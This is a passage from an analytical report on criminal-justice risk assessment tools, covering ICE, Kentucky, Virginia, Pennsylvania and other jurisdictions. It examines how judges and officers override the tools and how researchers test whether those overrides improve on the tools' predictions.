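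The RCA's designers chose its points without any known validation, while ICE trained the Hurricane Score on the records of people whose time in the programme had ended. In principle, this ties the score more closely to what people did. But ICE chose who entered the programme and how closely to watch them, and both choices affect the records. Someone who misses a check-in under strict supervision may look like an absconder, while someone under lighter supervision might have had no check-in to miss. The inventory entry doesn't define absconding or give an accuracy rate.

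DHS classes the model as "high-impact" and lists sex and age among its demographic variables. It reports testing before deployment, an impact assessment, an independent review by the department's chief AI officer, and continued monitoring. It acknowledges that a wrong score could lead to supervision that is too strict or too lenient. People cannot appeal, which DHS attributes in general terms to law, operational limits or government-wide guidance.

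Disagreements with this tool would be harder to count than disagreements with the RCA, because the entry describes a score but no recommended action. An officer who keeps an ankle monitor on someone with a score of 2 hasn't clearly overridden anything. To find out how much the score influences supervision, ICE would have to record what officers planned to do before they saw it, or compare similar reviews with and without it.

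## How judges depart from risk tools, and how the tools respond

When ICE changed its tool in June 2017, it altered the flight scores and removed the release recommendations on the same day, so Hausman could not tell which had the larger effect. Kentucky changed only the recommendations. Alex Albright, an economist, studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013, when judges received a prediction of how likely each defendant was to miss court or face a new arrest. In June 2011, a new policy also advised judges not to set money bail if the predicted risk was low enough.

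Judges had no more information about a defendant's risk in July 2011 than in May. Albright found that the recommendations themselves affected judges' decisions. An agency can therefore influence decisions without changing the prediction, by editing the table that converts risk levels into recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, offer a possible reason why advice can sway a judge even when it contains no new facts. Many of the judges they interviewed in Virginia said that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend is riskier for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. A recommendation to release may serve as a second opinion, so that the judge is blamed less if the person reoffends.

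The comparison used earlier for ICE officers shows how this could work. Suppose a judge considers a harmful release nine times as bad as a needless detention. She detains anyone whose chance of harm is above 10%. If the recommendation shields her enough that a harmful release is only four times as bad for her, the threshold rises to 20%. She then releases a defendant with a 15% chance of harm, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

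Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low risk score may give judges cover for leniency they already favoured. They proposed this to explain a strange result in Virginia, which in 2001 introduced a tool for people convicted of sex offences that could only make the sentencing guidelines harsher. A score above one of three cutoffs raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. People just above a cutoff got sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. But average sentences for rape fell after the state introduced the tool, although it had wanted them to rise. Stevenson and Doleac also consider whether the tool led judges to see these defendants as less dangerous than they had thought, but find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranks people and gives no reoffending rates.

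According to Pruss, an earlier paper by Albright, from 2019, found that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial gaps in release widened as a result, and the total number of releases did not rise. The recommendations could still have affected bail decisions, since dropping money bail for someone who would have paid it does not add a release. An overall override rate would not show the racial difference.

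Pruss concludes from research in several states that the effects of such tools have been small and have tended to fade. She quotes Megan Stevenson, who had studied Kentucky's reform and wrote in 2018 that there was "virtually no research showing that it has been effective". Short hearings may be part of the reason. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts, reports that bail hearings last two to five minutes. In that time the judge has to choose between detention, release with conditions and release without them, which leaves little time to weigh a score or write down an objection to it.

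### Virginia's diversion recommendation

Virginia's second tool covers people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and judges' departures from it are much better documented than those in Kentucky. The state abolished parole in 1994 and made people serve at least 85% of their sentences. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that lawmakers turned to risk assessment to keep the cost from overwhelming the prison system. They wanted to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and use the space for violent ones. A new agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, built the tool from a sample of 1,500 people and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

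According to Stevenson and Doleac, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in worksheets after the conviction to produce a recommended sentence range. The judge may depart from the range if she gives a written reason. The officer also completes a risk worksheet if the offence is a drug, larceny or fraud felony, the person has no violent conviction, and the range calls for jail or prison. The original version added points for factors including age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record to predict who would get a new felony conviction within three years.

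If the total is below a cutoff, the officer ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page, right under the recommended range. For someone facing jail, this means probation or another sentence without custody, and for someone facing prison it can also mean a shorter term in jail. A judge who wants to see the score has to look for it in the pages behind the cover.

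Judges diverted 44% of the people whose ticked box recommended diversion, and overrode the other 56% of these recommendations upward, towards a harsher sentence. They also diverted 16% of the people without a ticked box. The tool made no recommendation of its own for this group, but the guidelines recommended jail or prison, so these diversions were departures towards leniency.

The commission had set the original cutoff to pick out the 25% of people with the lowest risk. If the cutoff did so exactly, 250 out of 1,000 people would have a ticked box, and judges would divert 110 of them. Judges would also divert 120 of the other 750. The total of 230 is close to the legislature's target, but the tool would not have recommended more than half of the people diverted.

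Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the ticked box itself made a difference by comparing people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it, since the two groups pose nearly the same risk. Hausman's study of ICE used the same method, with the date in place of the score. Stevenson and Doleac found that people with a ticked box were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges paid attention to the box, though the gap would probably have been far larger if they had always followed it.

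To estimate what the tool did overall, they used a difference-in-differences design, which compares people the tool covered with people it didn't:

Effect = (covered after − covered before) − (not covered after − not covered before)

Suppose incarceration fell by 3 points among people the tool covered and also by 3 points among people whose offences it didn't cover. Something other than the tool probably caused both declines, and the tool's estimated effect is zero.

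The actual estimate for nonviolent offenders was also close to zero. Judges had given people with low scores less time in custody and people with high scores more, without reducing the total. If the scores had given judges useful information, this shift should have prevented some crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. In their most favourable analysis, slightly fewer people faced new felony charges five to seven years later. But sentences in that group of cases may also have been about 4% longer, which would prevent some crime regardless of how judges chose whom to lock up. The version published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

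### Leniency towards the young

If judges departed from the tool because they thought it misjudged risk, their departures should correlate with another measure of risk. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac trained a separate model on earlier cases and checked whether its predictions explained which people judges diverted, among people with the same score and recommended sentence. The predictions did not explain the judges' choices. This doesn't prove that judges were wrong about risk or indifferent to it, because they can learn things in court that never reach a database.

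Age explained the departures much better. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert someone under 23 than an older person with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not the box was ticked. They were also more likely to divert women and people without jobs. The researchers suggest that judges were showing mercy. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they are more impulsive and many will grow out of crime. Youth is also one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the same fact that raises a defendant's risk score can lead a judge to be more lenient.

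The sentencing theory behind many of these tools leaves room for the judges' view. *Assessing Risk* traces it to the legal scholar Norval Morris, who argued that desert sets an upper limit on punishment, and that a judge may consider risk only below that limit. If a 20-year-old deserves less than a 40-year-old for the same theft, his limit is lower, and a high risk score can't raise it. A more accurate score would not settle this disagreement either. (Virginia's sex offence tool fits the theory poorly, unless the ordinary range was far below what people deserved, because it raises the upper limit on the basis of risk.)

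Introducing the tool still hurt young defendants, though judges' overrides prevented most of the potential harm. Compared with older defendants, their chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points, and their sentences grew by 12%. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, full compliance with the recommendations would have raised their chance of incarceration by 15 points and their sentences by around half (the paper gives 53% in its introduction and about 45% later).

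### Race, and the courts that listened most

The results on race are less clear. Across Virginia, the tool had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and white defendants, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among the judges whose sentences changed most at the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', and their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points. The evidence for the second figure is weaker.

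Part of the increase arose because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and the rest came from how judges used their discretion. Among defendants whose scores were too high for a diversion recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. The researchers rightly call this part of their work exploratory, since some judges will look responsive only because a few unusual cases fell near the cutoff.

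Full compliance might also have widened the racial gap in incarceration. In one simulation, it raised Black defendants' relative chance of incarceration by 3.7 points, but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when diversion could include a short jail sentence. Judges' discretion in Virginia protected one group with high scores and may have harmed another, so an administrator who wanted judges to override the tool more or less often would first need to specify which overrides to change.

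Judges differ a great deal in how they use risk tools. The American Constitution Society (2018), in a brief on risk assessment, notes that some judges follow the recommendations while others release far fewer low-risk people. In a survey of Virginia judges cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent tool's results, and 38% relied mainly on experience. One judge explained his position by saying, "I also don't go to psychics." Use of the tool also seems to have declined over the years, which suggests that working with it did not persuade judges of its value.

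### Departures that nobody has to explain

Virginia collects written reasons from judges for only some departures, which limits what an agency can learn from their disagreement. The diversion recommendation widens the range of sentences that comply with the guidelines, but the ordinary range still complies, so a judge can reject the recommendation and sentence within that range without giving a written reason.

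Tyler and Denise are invented defendants, both convicted of larceny and both facing about six months in jail under the guidelines. Tyler is 20, and the points for his age put his risk score above the cutoff. Denise is 45 and scores below it, so the tool recommends against jail. The judge gives Tyler probation because he is young, and she has to explain in writing why she departed from the guidelines. She then gives Denise six months, against the tool's recommendation, but doesn't have to write anything because the sentence is within the ordinary guideline range.

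The commission therefore gets explanations when judges are more lenient than the tool recommends but not when they are harsher, even though judges rejected more than half of the tool's diversion recommendations. ICE's "supervisor to determine" cells left a similar gap.

This also explains how two very different figures can describe the same courts. Stevenson and Doleac report that judges' compliance with the guidelines has stayed around 80% since 2000, with departures split evenly between harsher and milder sentences. Denise's sentence counts towards the 80%, even though the judge refused the diversion the tool recommended.

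A judge who departs from the tool may not be acting on their own reasons. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor and defence often agree on a sentence in advance. The judge can reject the deal, but then has to hand the case to a colleague. Prosecutors see the risk result while they are negotiating, so a prosecutor who refuses to offer diversion has in effect overridden the tool before the judge reads the file. Stevenson and Doleac use "judges" as shorthand but acknowledge that prosecutors have a large part in these decisions.

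Some overrides had little to do with the tool's quality. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy organisation, reports that some Virginia judges said they had no training in using the tool, and others pointed to a lack of diversion programmes. Better scoring would not fix a lack of treatment programmes near a defendant's home. The commission could have spotted this problem early if judges had been asked to explain briefly why they sent someone like Denise to jail.

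Only about 70% of people who appeared eligible for the nonviolent tool had a completed risk worksheet. This is partly because the researchers defined eligibility broadly. But when an officer left out the worksheet, the person had no score and the judge had no recommendation to override, so the commission had no override to count.

### Pennsylvania's unread advice

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission built its tool under even heavier criticism, and removed so much from it that judges had little left to disagree with. The legislature ordered the tool in 2010, and the version introduced in July 2020 gives people 0 to 18 points for their age, gender, offence and record, then sorts them into low, typical and high risk. Pruss explains that judges see neither the points nor the risk level. A small box on the sentencing form contains "Additional Information" for people with low or high risk and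 "NA" for everyone else.

The first label is advice to find out more, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the person's history. The commission hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison. So the tool could affect a sentence only if the judge noticed the label, ordered a report she wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and changed her mind because of the report.

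Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the label, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. She had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so other judges may consult the label even less. The commission's figures support her finding, since judges ordered reports at the same rate before and after the tool was introduced.

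Most of these judges ordered reports by habit, some for every trial case, some only for serious ones, and some almost never. An override rate would be meaningless here, because they didn't need to read the form to follow their habits.

Several judges could not have read the label because they didn't know where it was. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether their county was using the tool. The commission had planned six months of training starting in January 2020, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed it.

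Other judges considered the advice and thought it was bad. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant who faces a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep people locked up for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Nearly half said the reports weren't helpful, because in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. This is a sound objection to the recommended action, whether or not the score is right.

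Some judges also simply disliked having a formula in the courtroom. About half worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most of them followed the ordinary sentencing guidelines, and many wanted more data. Only one of the four judges who strongly supported risk tools regularly looked at this one.

### How the Pennsylvania and Virginia tools changed

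Pennsylvania's commission made its main changes to the tool before any judge could override it. From 2017 to 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements, nearly all hostile. Critics argued that the tool would carry racial bias from policing into sentencing, and probation officers objected to the extra work. According to Pruss, the commission responded by changing the outcome the tool predicts from rearrest to reconviction, because arrests depend partly on whom the police stop. It also removed the display of the person's risk score and where that score fell among other people's.

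Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University also audited the tool in 2019 and recommended four changes. The commission accepted two of them. It raised the cutoff for high risk and left out a separate scale for violent crime that produced too many false alarms. It kept gender as a factor and kept the high-risk category, which the auditors had found to be less accurate. The probation departments did not get more staff for the reports the tool was supposed to generate.

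The revisions addressed some of the critics' objections, but they also removed the parts that judges might have used. More than half of the judges Pruss interviewed wanted different information, and one said it would be better if the form just gave the risk level. If the critics were right about racial bias, a tool that nobody reads is safer than the one the commission first proposed, and activists who had fought that proposal considered the outcome a win, though the tool had taken a decade of work. The final version met the legislature's requirement that the commission adopt a tool, whether or not anyone used it, so the commission faced little legal pressure to change it again when judges ignored it.

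Stevenson and Doleac describe two changes that Virginia made to its nonviolent tool after it went into use. In one, in July 2004, the commission raised the cutoff by three points, so that people with slightly higher scores also got a diversion recommendation. Judges in the period the researchers studied were rejecting more than half of these recommendations. ICE removed its tool's release recommendations after staff rejected most of them, whereas Virginia recommended diversion for more people. The 2004 change affected too few people for the researchers to measure its effect, but it shows that an agency can keep a lenient recommendation that its users often reject.

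The second edit, in 2013, removed socioeconomic factors such as employment from the tool. Judges had already been more likely to divert people without jobs than the tool's score would suggest. The edit moved the tool closer to what judges were doing, but that alone is no evidence that their departures caused it. Scholars had long criticised such factors as stand-ins for poverty and race, which would have been reason enough to remove them. The commission receives a worksheet with the final sentence in every felony case, along with the judges' written reasons, so it has the information it needs to revise the tool in response to departures. Showing that it did so would require a memo like the one ICE sent its field offices in January 2014.

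Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the 2013 edit changed incarceration rates, sentence lengths, racial gaps or reoffending. This may be because the edit could change the overall incarceration rate only slightly. If the new points moved one person in ten across the cutoff, all in the same direction, and crossing it changed the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points, the overall rate would change by only 0.6 points. In practice, some people would cross in each direction, making the net change smaller. ICE's 2017 edit, by contrast, removed every release recommendation at once.

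The outcome was different in Harris County, Texas, where judges' departures became evidence in a lawsuit. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports that a federal judge found the county's judges had departed from release recommendations up to 66% of the time. The recommendations came from the pretrial services department, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement with a score alone. An appeals court agreed that the county's cash bail system was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice, and the case ended in a detailed consent decree. As in the New York case against ICE, a court used the pattern of decisions to evaluate the people making them, and the remedy applied to the bail process.

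### Judges and ICE staff compared

Virginia's judges and ICE's staff both rejected more than half of the lenient recommendations they received. But ICE staff almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, while Virginia's judges diverted 16% of the people for whom the guidelines recommended custody and the tool recommended no alternative. This difference fits Hausman's suggestion that ICE staff comply because they lack a judge's independence, though the comparison is rough because not recommending an alternative is weaker advice than explicitly recommending detention.

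Judges' independence also has limits. Virginia's legislature reappoints judges every eight years, and in 2009 it formally began to consider their compliance with the guidelines. This puts no pressure on judges to follow the tool for someone like Denise, because jailing her counts as compliance, but it does put some pressure on them not to be lenient with someone like Tyler. Stevenson and Doleac argue that a risk tool is unlikely to deliver a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. The only formal pressure they describe in Virginia was to follow the guidelines, which did not discourage the departures that mattered most to the diversion policy.

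Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, also think that the way courts have introduced pretrial tools has limited what the tools could achieve. But courts can't simply copy ICE's methods. ICE's headquarters could edit the tool, send a memo to every field office and expect supervisors to comply, whereas a sentencing commission has to persuade judges who may see exercising their own judgment as the main purpose of their job.

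Courts disclose much more about their risk tools than ICE does. Evans and Koulish had to sue to get ICE's scoring rules, while Stevenson and Doleac got Virginia's sentencing data, including the risk scores, through a public records request. Virginia's sentencing commission also keeps a log of every change to the guidelines, and Pennsylvania's published the testimony against its tool and recordings of its meetings. Outsiders can therefore check whether a court's tool changed and what its critics had said, even when it is uncertain whether the criticism led to the change.

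ICE's records were better in one respect, however, because officers had to mark whether they agreed with the RCA's recommendation each time they ran it. Researchers could therefore count every answer, even a careless one. In Pennsylvania, a judge who never looks at the label leaves the same paperwork as one who reads it and decides that a report would only keep the defendant in jail longer. The commission could see from its data that the tool had changed nothing, but it took interviews to find out that some judges objected to the advice and others had never heard of it.

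## Whether overrides improve on the tool, and how this is tested

Testing an override means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the officer had followed the tool's recommendation. Even a full record of who disagreed with the tool, and why, isn't enough to tell whether they were right. When an officer detains someone the tool recommended for release, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released.

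### The missing outcomes

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people low risk and recommends releasing them all. Officers release 500 and detain the other 500. Of the people they release, 50 miss court or face a new arrest, which researchers call misconduct. The officers may have chosen well or badly:

| | Officers detain the riskier people | Officers choose at random | Officers detain the safer people |
|---|---|---|---|
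| Released | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Misconduct among the released | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Detained | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Misconduct there would have been among the detained | 150 | 50 | 10 |

The agency can fill in only the first three rows, which are the same in every column. A million more cases of this kind would still leave the fourth row empty. The agency can work out only that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate between 5% and 55%. This is the problem of selective labels, and it means an agency can't use its own records to show that upward overrides that put people in detention were wrong.

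Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced the same difficulty with real bail cases. Depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

Researchers can observe the outcomes of downward overrides. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and the police arrest him a month later, the arrest is on file. Researchers can therefore use the records to count mistaken releases, but not mistaken detentions.

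Even these outcomes are easy to misread. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, people whom judges released against the tool's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than people whom judges released in line with it. This gap doesn't show that the lenient overrides were failing, because the tool had already rated the people released against its advice as riskier. The judges may well have agreed, and thought only that they were releasing the safest people in a risky group. Checking that would require knowing how the rest of the group would have behaved if they had been released instead of jailed.

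### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Researchers can get around this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Angelova and colleagues did this with 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. ICE staff, by contrast, almost never released people their tool recommended detaining. Because the judges worked in shifts, the assignment of judges was close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place.

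According to Angelova and colleagues, a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. Angelova and colleagues build on that work by testing whether judges who see the tool's advice, and can reject it, do better than the advice itself.

A strict judge will usually have less misconduct among the people she releases simply because she releases fewer of them. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

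Effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate

Both rates cover only released people. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, she is compared with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks people as the tool does but uses a different cutoff for release gets an effect of zero. A positive effect means her overrides worsened the choice of whom to release.

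The tool's rate is the hard part, because some of the people it would release are people the judges detained. Suppose 80% of defendants score at or below some cutoff, and judges treat this group as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Judges | Share of the group they release | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 12% |
| Middling | 80% | 14% |
| Lenient | 90% | 16% |

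Because the judges got similar defendants, the rise from 12% to 16% comes from releasing more of the group. Each extra 10 points of release adds 2 points of misconduct, so extending the line to a judge who releases the whole group gives 18%. No outcomes are missing for such a judge, and 18% is the estimate for the tool. A judge who releases 80% of all her defendants and has a misconduct rate of 20% has therefore raised the rate by 2 points by overriding the tool.

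In the real data, overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The remaining 10% beat the tool.

The method depends on extending the line beyond the data. The extension is fairly short in this city, where judges released 83% of defendants overall. The method wouldn't work for ICE's New York office after June 2017, because the office released without bond under 2% of the people it arrested, which is too few to estimate what would have happened if it had released everyone.

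The comparison also assumes that judges have only one legitimate aim. The law in this city required bail judges to consider only misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers looked only at missed hearings, only at new arrests or only at arrests for violent crimes. The same comparison would be unfair at sentencing, because a judge in Virginia who is lenient with a 20-year-old may be acting out of mercy rather than making a prediction.

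### Showing the tool in only some cases

A court can also run an experiment in which it scores every defendant but decides at random whether the judge sees the score. Suppose judges detain 300 of the 1,000 defendants in each group. If there are 100 cases of misconduct when judges see the score and 120 when they don't, the tool helped them choose whom to detain. The analyst still can't observe what the detained people would have done if released, but doesn't need to estimate it to compare the totals, because the two groups are alike on average.

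The result is harder to interpret if the tool also changes how many people judges detain. If judges detain 350 people with the tool and 300 without it, misconduct should fall even if they chose the extra 50 at random.

Recommendations hidden from judges can also be used to measure the tool's influence. Suppose judges who see the recommendation depart from it in 20% of cases, while judges who can't see it decide differently from it in 25%. Showing the recommendation then raised agreement with it by only about 5 cases in 100, although the 80% compliance rate alone would suggest much more influence.

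*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017) used a natural experiment that closely approximated a randomised one to evaluate how forecasts affected release decisions by Pennsylvania's parole board.

Experiments of this kind test the tool more directly than they test the overrides. Judges might do better with the tool than without it, and better still if they always followed it. To test the second possibility, a court would have to apply the recommendation automatically in some randomly chosen cases, which most judges would presumably refuse to allow.

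### Federal probation

People on probation or parole live in the community whatever their level of supervision, so an agency can see how all of them behave. This makes the federal study of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) a more direct test. Officers' overrides nearly always raised the tool's risk level, and Cohen and colleagues checked whether the adjusted levels predicted rearrest within 24 months better than the original ones.

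They measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve). Pick at random one person who had a new arrest and one who didn't. The AUC is the chance that the first had the higher risk level, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For the people with overrides, the results were:

| Reason for the override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
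| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Over half of these overrides came under a standing policy for certain kinds of people. The largest group had convictions for sex offences, and officers put 93% of them on the highest level. Nearly every pair of people in this group then has the same level, so the AUC has to be close to 0.5. The drop is therefore weak evidence about officers' skill at judging individual cases, but the policy did remove a useful distinction between low and moderate risk. In this group, 6.5% of the people the tool had rated low risk had a new arrest, compared with 25% of those it had rated moderate, and the overrides put nearly all of them on the same level.

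Overrides also weakened the prediction of sexual reoffending in a Canadian study of young people by Schmidt and colleagues (2016), which Cohen and colleagues cite. This matters because a defender of the policy could argue that it was meant to prevent new sex offences, which a count of all arrests would mostly miss. Cohen and colleagues add that many people under federal supervision for sex offences have fewer new arrests than other people under supervision. The federal system has since told officers to wait for a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

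The discretionary overrides are a fairer test of officers' judgement, and the loss of accuracy was much smaller for them. But the AUC in the table only compares people with overrides to one another, so it doesn't show whether officers picked the right people to move up.

The study also found that the odds of a new arrest were about 60% lower for people with overrides than for a matched group without them. This does not show that people with overrides were safer than others with the same score, because the model also adjusts for the final supervision level. It therefore largely compares people whom officers moved from low to high with people who scored high in their own right. The lower odds mean that the new label overstated the risk of the people who were moved up.

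Cohen and colleagues also describe an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, which offers a better comparison. People with overrides were rearrested at about the same rate as people without overrides who had the same original risk level. If officers had been spotting risk that the tool missed, the people they moved up should have been rearrested more often than those they left at the original level.

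Closer supervision could have hidden such a difference by preventing arrests. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% whether they sorted people by the old levels or the new ones. That argument fails because both figures count the same arrests of the same people, so they would match no matter how many arrests supervision prevented. Still, supervision could explain the earlier study's result only if it had canceled out the extra danger almost exactly.

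### The Level of Service tools

Researchers have found much the same with the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, another tool for people on probation or leaving custody, and with its version for young people. Cohen and colleagues review several Canadian studies, including one of 26,150 people by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012). In that study, officers raised the risk level for 14.9% of people and lowered it for 1.6%. They overrode it for 35.1% of people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of everyone else. The adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original levels. A later study by the same researchers found that overrides weakened prediction for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people.

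In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, staff overrode the tool's risk level for 74% of young people with sex offences and 41.6% of the others, always to raise it. Overrides this frequent are closer to a second, unwritten scoring rule than to exceptions.

Guay and Parent (2018) found that overrides reduced accuracy even though most were lenient, so harshness may not explain all of the loss. Officers in their sample changed the risk level for 237 of 3,646 people and lowered it for 144 of them. For those 237 people, the new levels predicted reoffending less well than the old ones. The sample is small, and Cohen and colleagues don't give separate results for upward and downward overrides, so one kind might have caused most of the loss.

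Rare overrides may do little harm. McCafferty (2015) studied a different tool for young people in Ohio, where staff overrode about 7% of ratings. Accuracy fell there too, but the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Parole in Georgia

The most favourable evidence for upward overrides comes from Georgia. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people leaving prison on parole between 2013 and 2015, whom the state scored from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 5 led to a recommendation of standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision. The researchers looked at the 8,352 people with scores next to a cutoff (5, 6, 8 and 9). Parole officers moved 941 of them up and 1,254 down. (One of the paper's tables swaps these two counts.) The share with a new arrest within three years was:

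| Recommended level | Officer followed it | Officer moved the person up | Officer moved the person down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | not possible |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | not possible | 66.6% |

After various adjustments for people's backgrounds, upward overrides went with 5.2 to 8.0 points less reoffending. Downward overrides made no statistically significant difference.

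In both Georgia and the federal system, people whom officers moved to a higher risk level had fewer arrests than expected at that level. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a failed prediction, while Assamidanov and Powell treat it as successful supervision. Either could be right, because a dangerous person kept out of trouble by supervision and a harmless person misjudged by an officer would both have few arrests.

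To tell the two apart, the Georgia study relies on the random assignment of parole officers. This makes officers' caseloads alike, but the main analysis compares the people an officer moved with the people she didn't, and her choices within her caseload aren't random. Comparing officers who often raise the level with officers who rarely do, as Angelova and colleagues did with lenient and strict judges, would have been more convincing.

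Assamidanov and Powell argue that the real benefit may be even larger, because officers tended to raise the level of people with violent convictions or electronic monitoring, who should have been riskier. But these people also had fewer past arrests for drugs (1.3 on average, against 1.9 among those whose level officers left unchanged) and for property crime (1.9 against 2.2). The study counts any new felony or misdemeanour arrest, so an arrest for shoplifting counts as much as one for assault. When the researchers adjusted for criminal history, the estimated benefit shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points. Judged by their records, then, these people were less likely to be rearrested, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. Powell works for the Georgia department that supervises these officers.

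Even if the whole effect is real, it could come entirely from closer supervision rather than from the officers' judgement. Supervising 941 randomly chosen people more closely might have prevented just as many arrests. The result for downward overrides is more useful to an agency short of staff, because officers reduced supervision for over a thousand people with no detectable rise in reoffending.

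### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County is the clearest example of overrides that helped. After the county introduced its tool in 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. Most of these were close to the correct score, which the county could calculate later, but some were far off.

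Workers often noticed when a score was too low. In their original study, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Workers investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Of the investigated calls, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those that should have scored higher and 15% of the others. The workers had apparently found families who needed help but whose scores were too low.

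In a later, more cautious version of their study, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the fault didn't occur at random, so calls with wrong scores may have differed from other calls in ways that workers could see. After adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the worker, they still found that workers investigated calls that had been scored too low more often, and that these investigations led to services more often.

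The two versions differ on false alarms. The tool put a "mandatory" label on the highest-scoring calls, which workers could close only with a supervisor's approval. The original study reported that workers investigated 57% of calls with a mistaken label, compared with 66% of all labelled calls, and presented this as a sign that they resisted the error. In the later version, workers seemed more likely to investigate a call if it had a mistaken label than if it had none, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This evidence is weak because the later version covers only 41 mistakenly labelled calls, but people could plausibly be slower to correct a mistake when they need a supervisor's permission.

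The researchers suggest that workers could catch errors because they could hear the allegation and open the original records, where the true values were still visible. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. By contrast, the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues mostly decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes.

The workers mainly corrected for bad data. The "correct" score is only the one the tool would have displayed with the right inputs, so the study doesn't show that workers could outperform a tool that was working properly. It also has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows how many of the calls that workers closed should have led to services.

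The workers also narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest scores, it would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. The workers investigated 62% and 53%. They responded to the score in much the same way regardless of the child's race, so the smaller gap came from the other information they used.

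Judges in Maryland were more selective about which errors they corrected. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of cases there in which the sentences recommended to judges contained mistakes. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### Which overrides help

Overrides seem to help most when the person overriding the tool has relevant information that it lacks. The hotline workers had the true records, and the best bail judges seem to have had a similar advantage. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that imitated judges' decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The judges who beat the original tool also beat this imitation, so they were probably using relevant facts that the tool didn't have. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation,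 which means they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently to the tool's facts and ignoring everything else.

The better and weaker judges relied on different extra information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warning signs that pretrial staff had noted on the report. They also set money bail more often, which can free a risky defendant who has cash and hold a safe one who doesn't.

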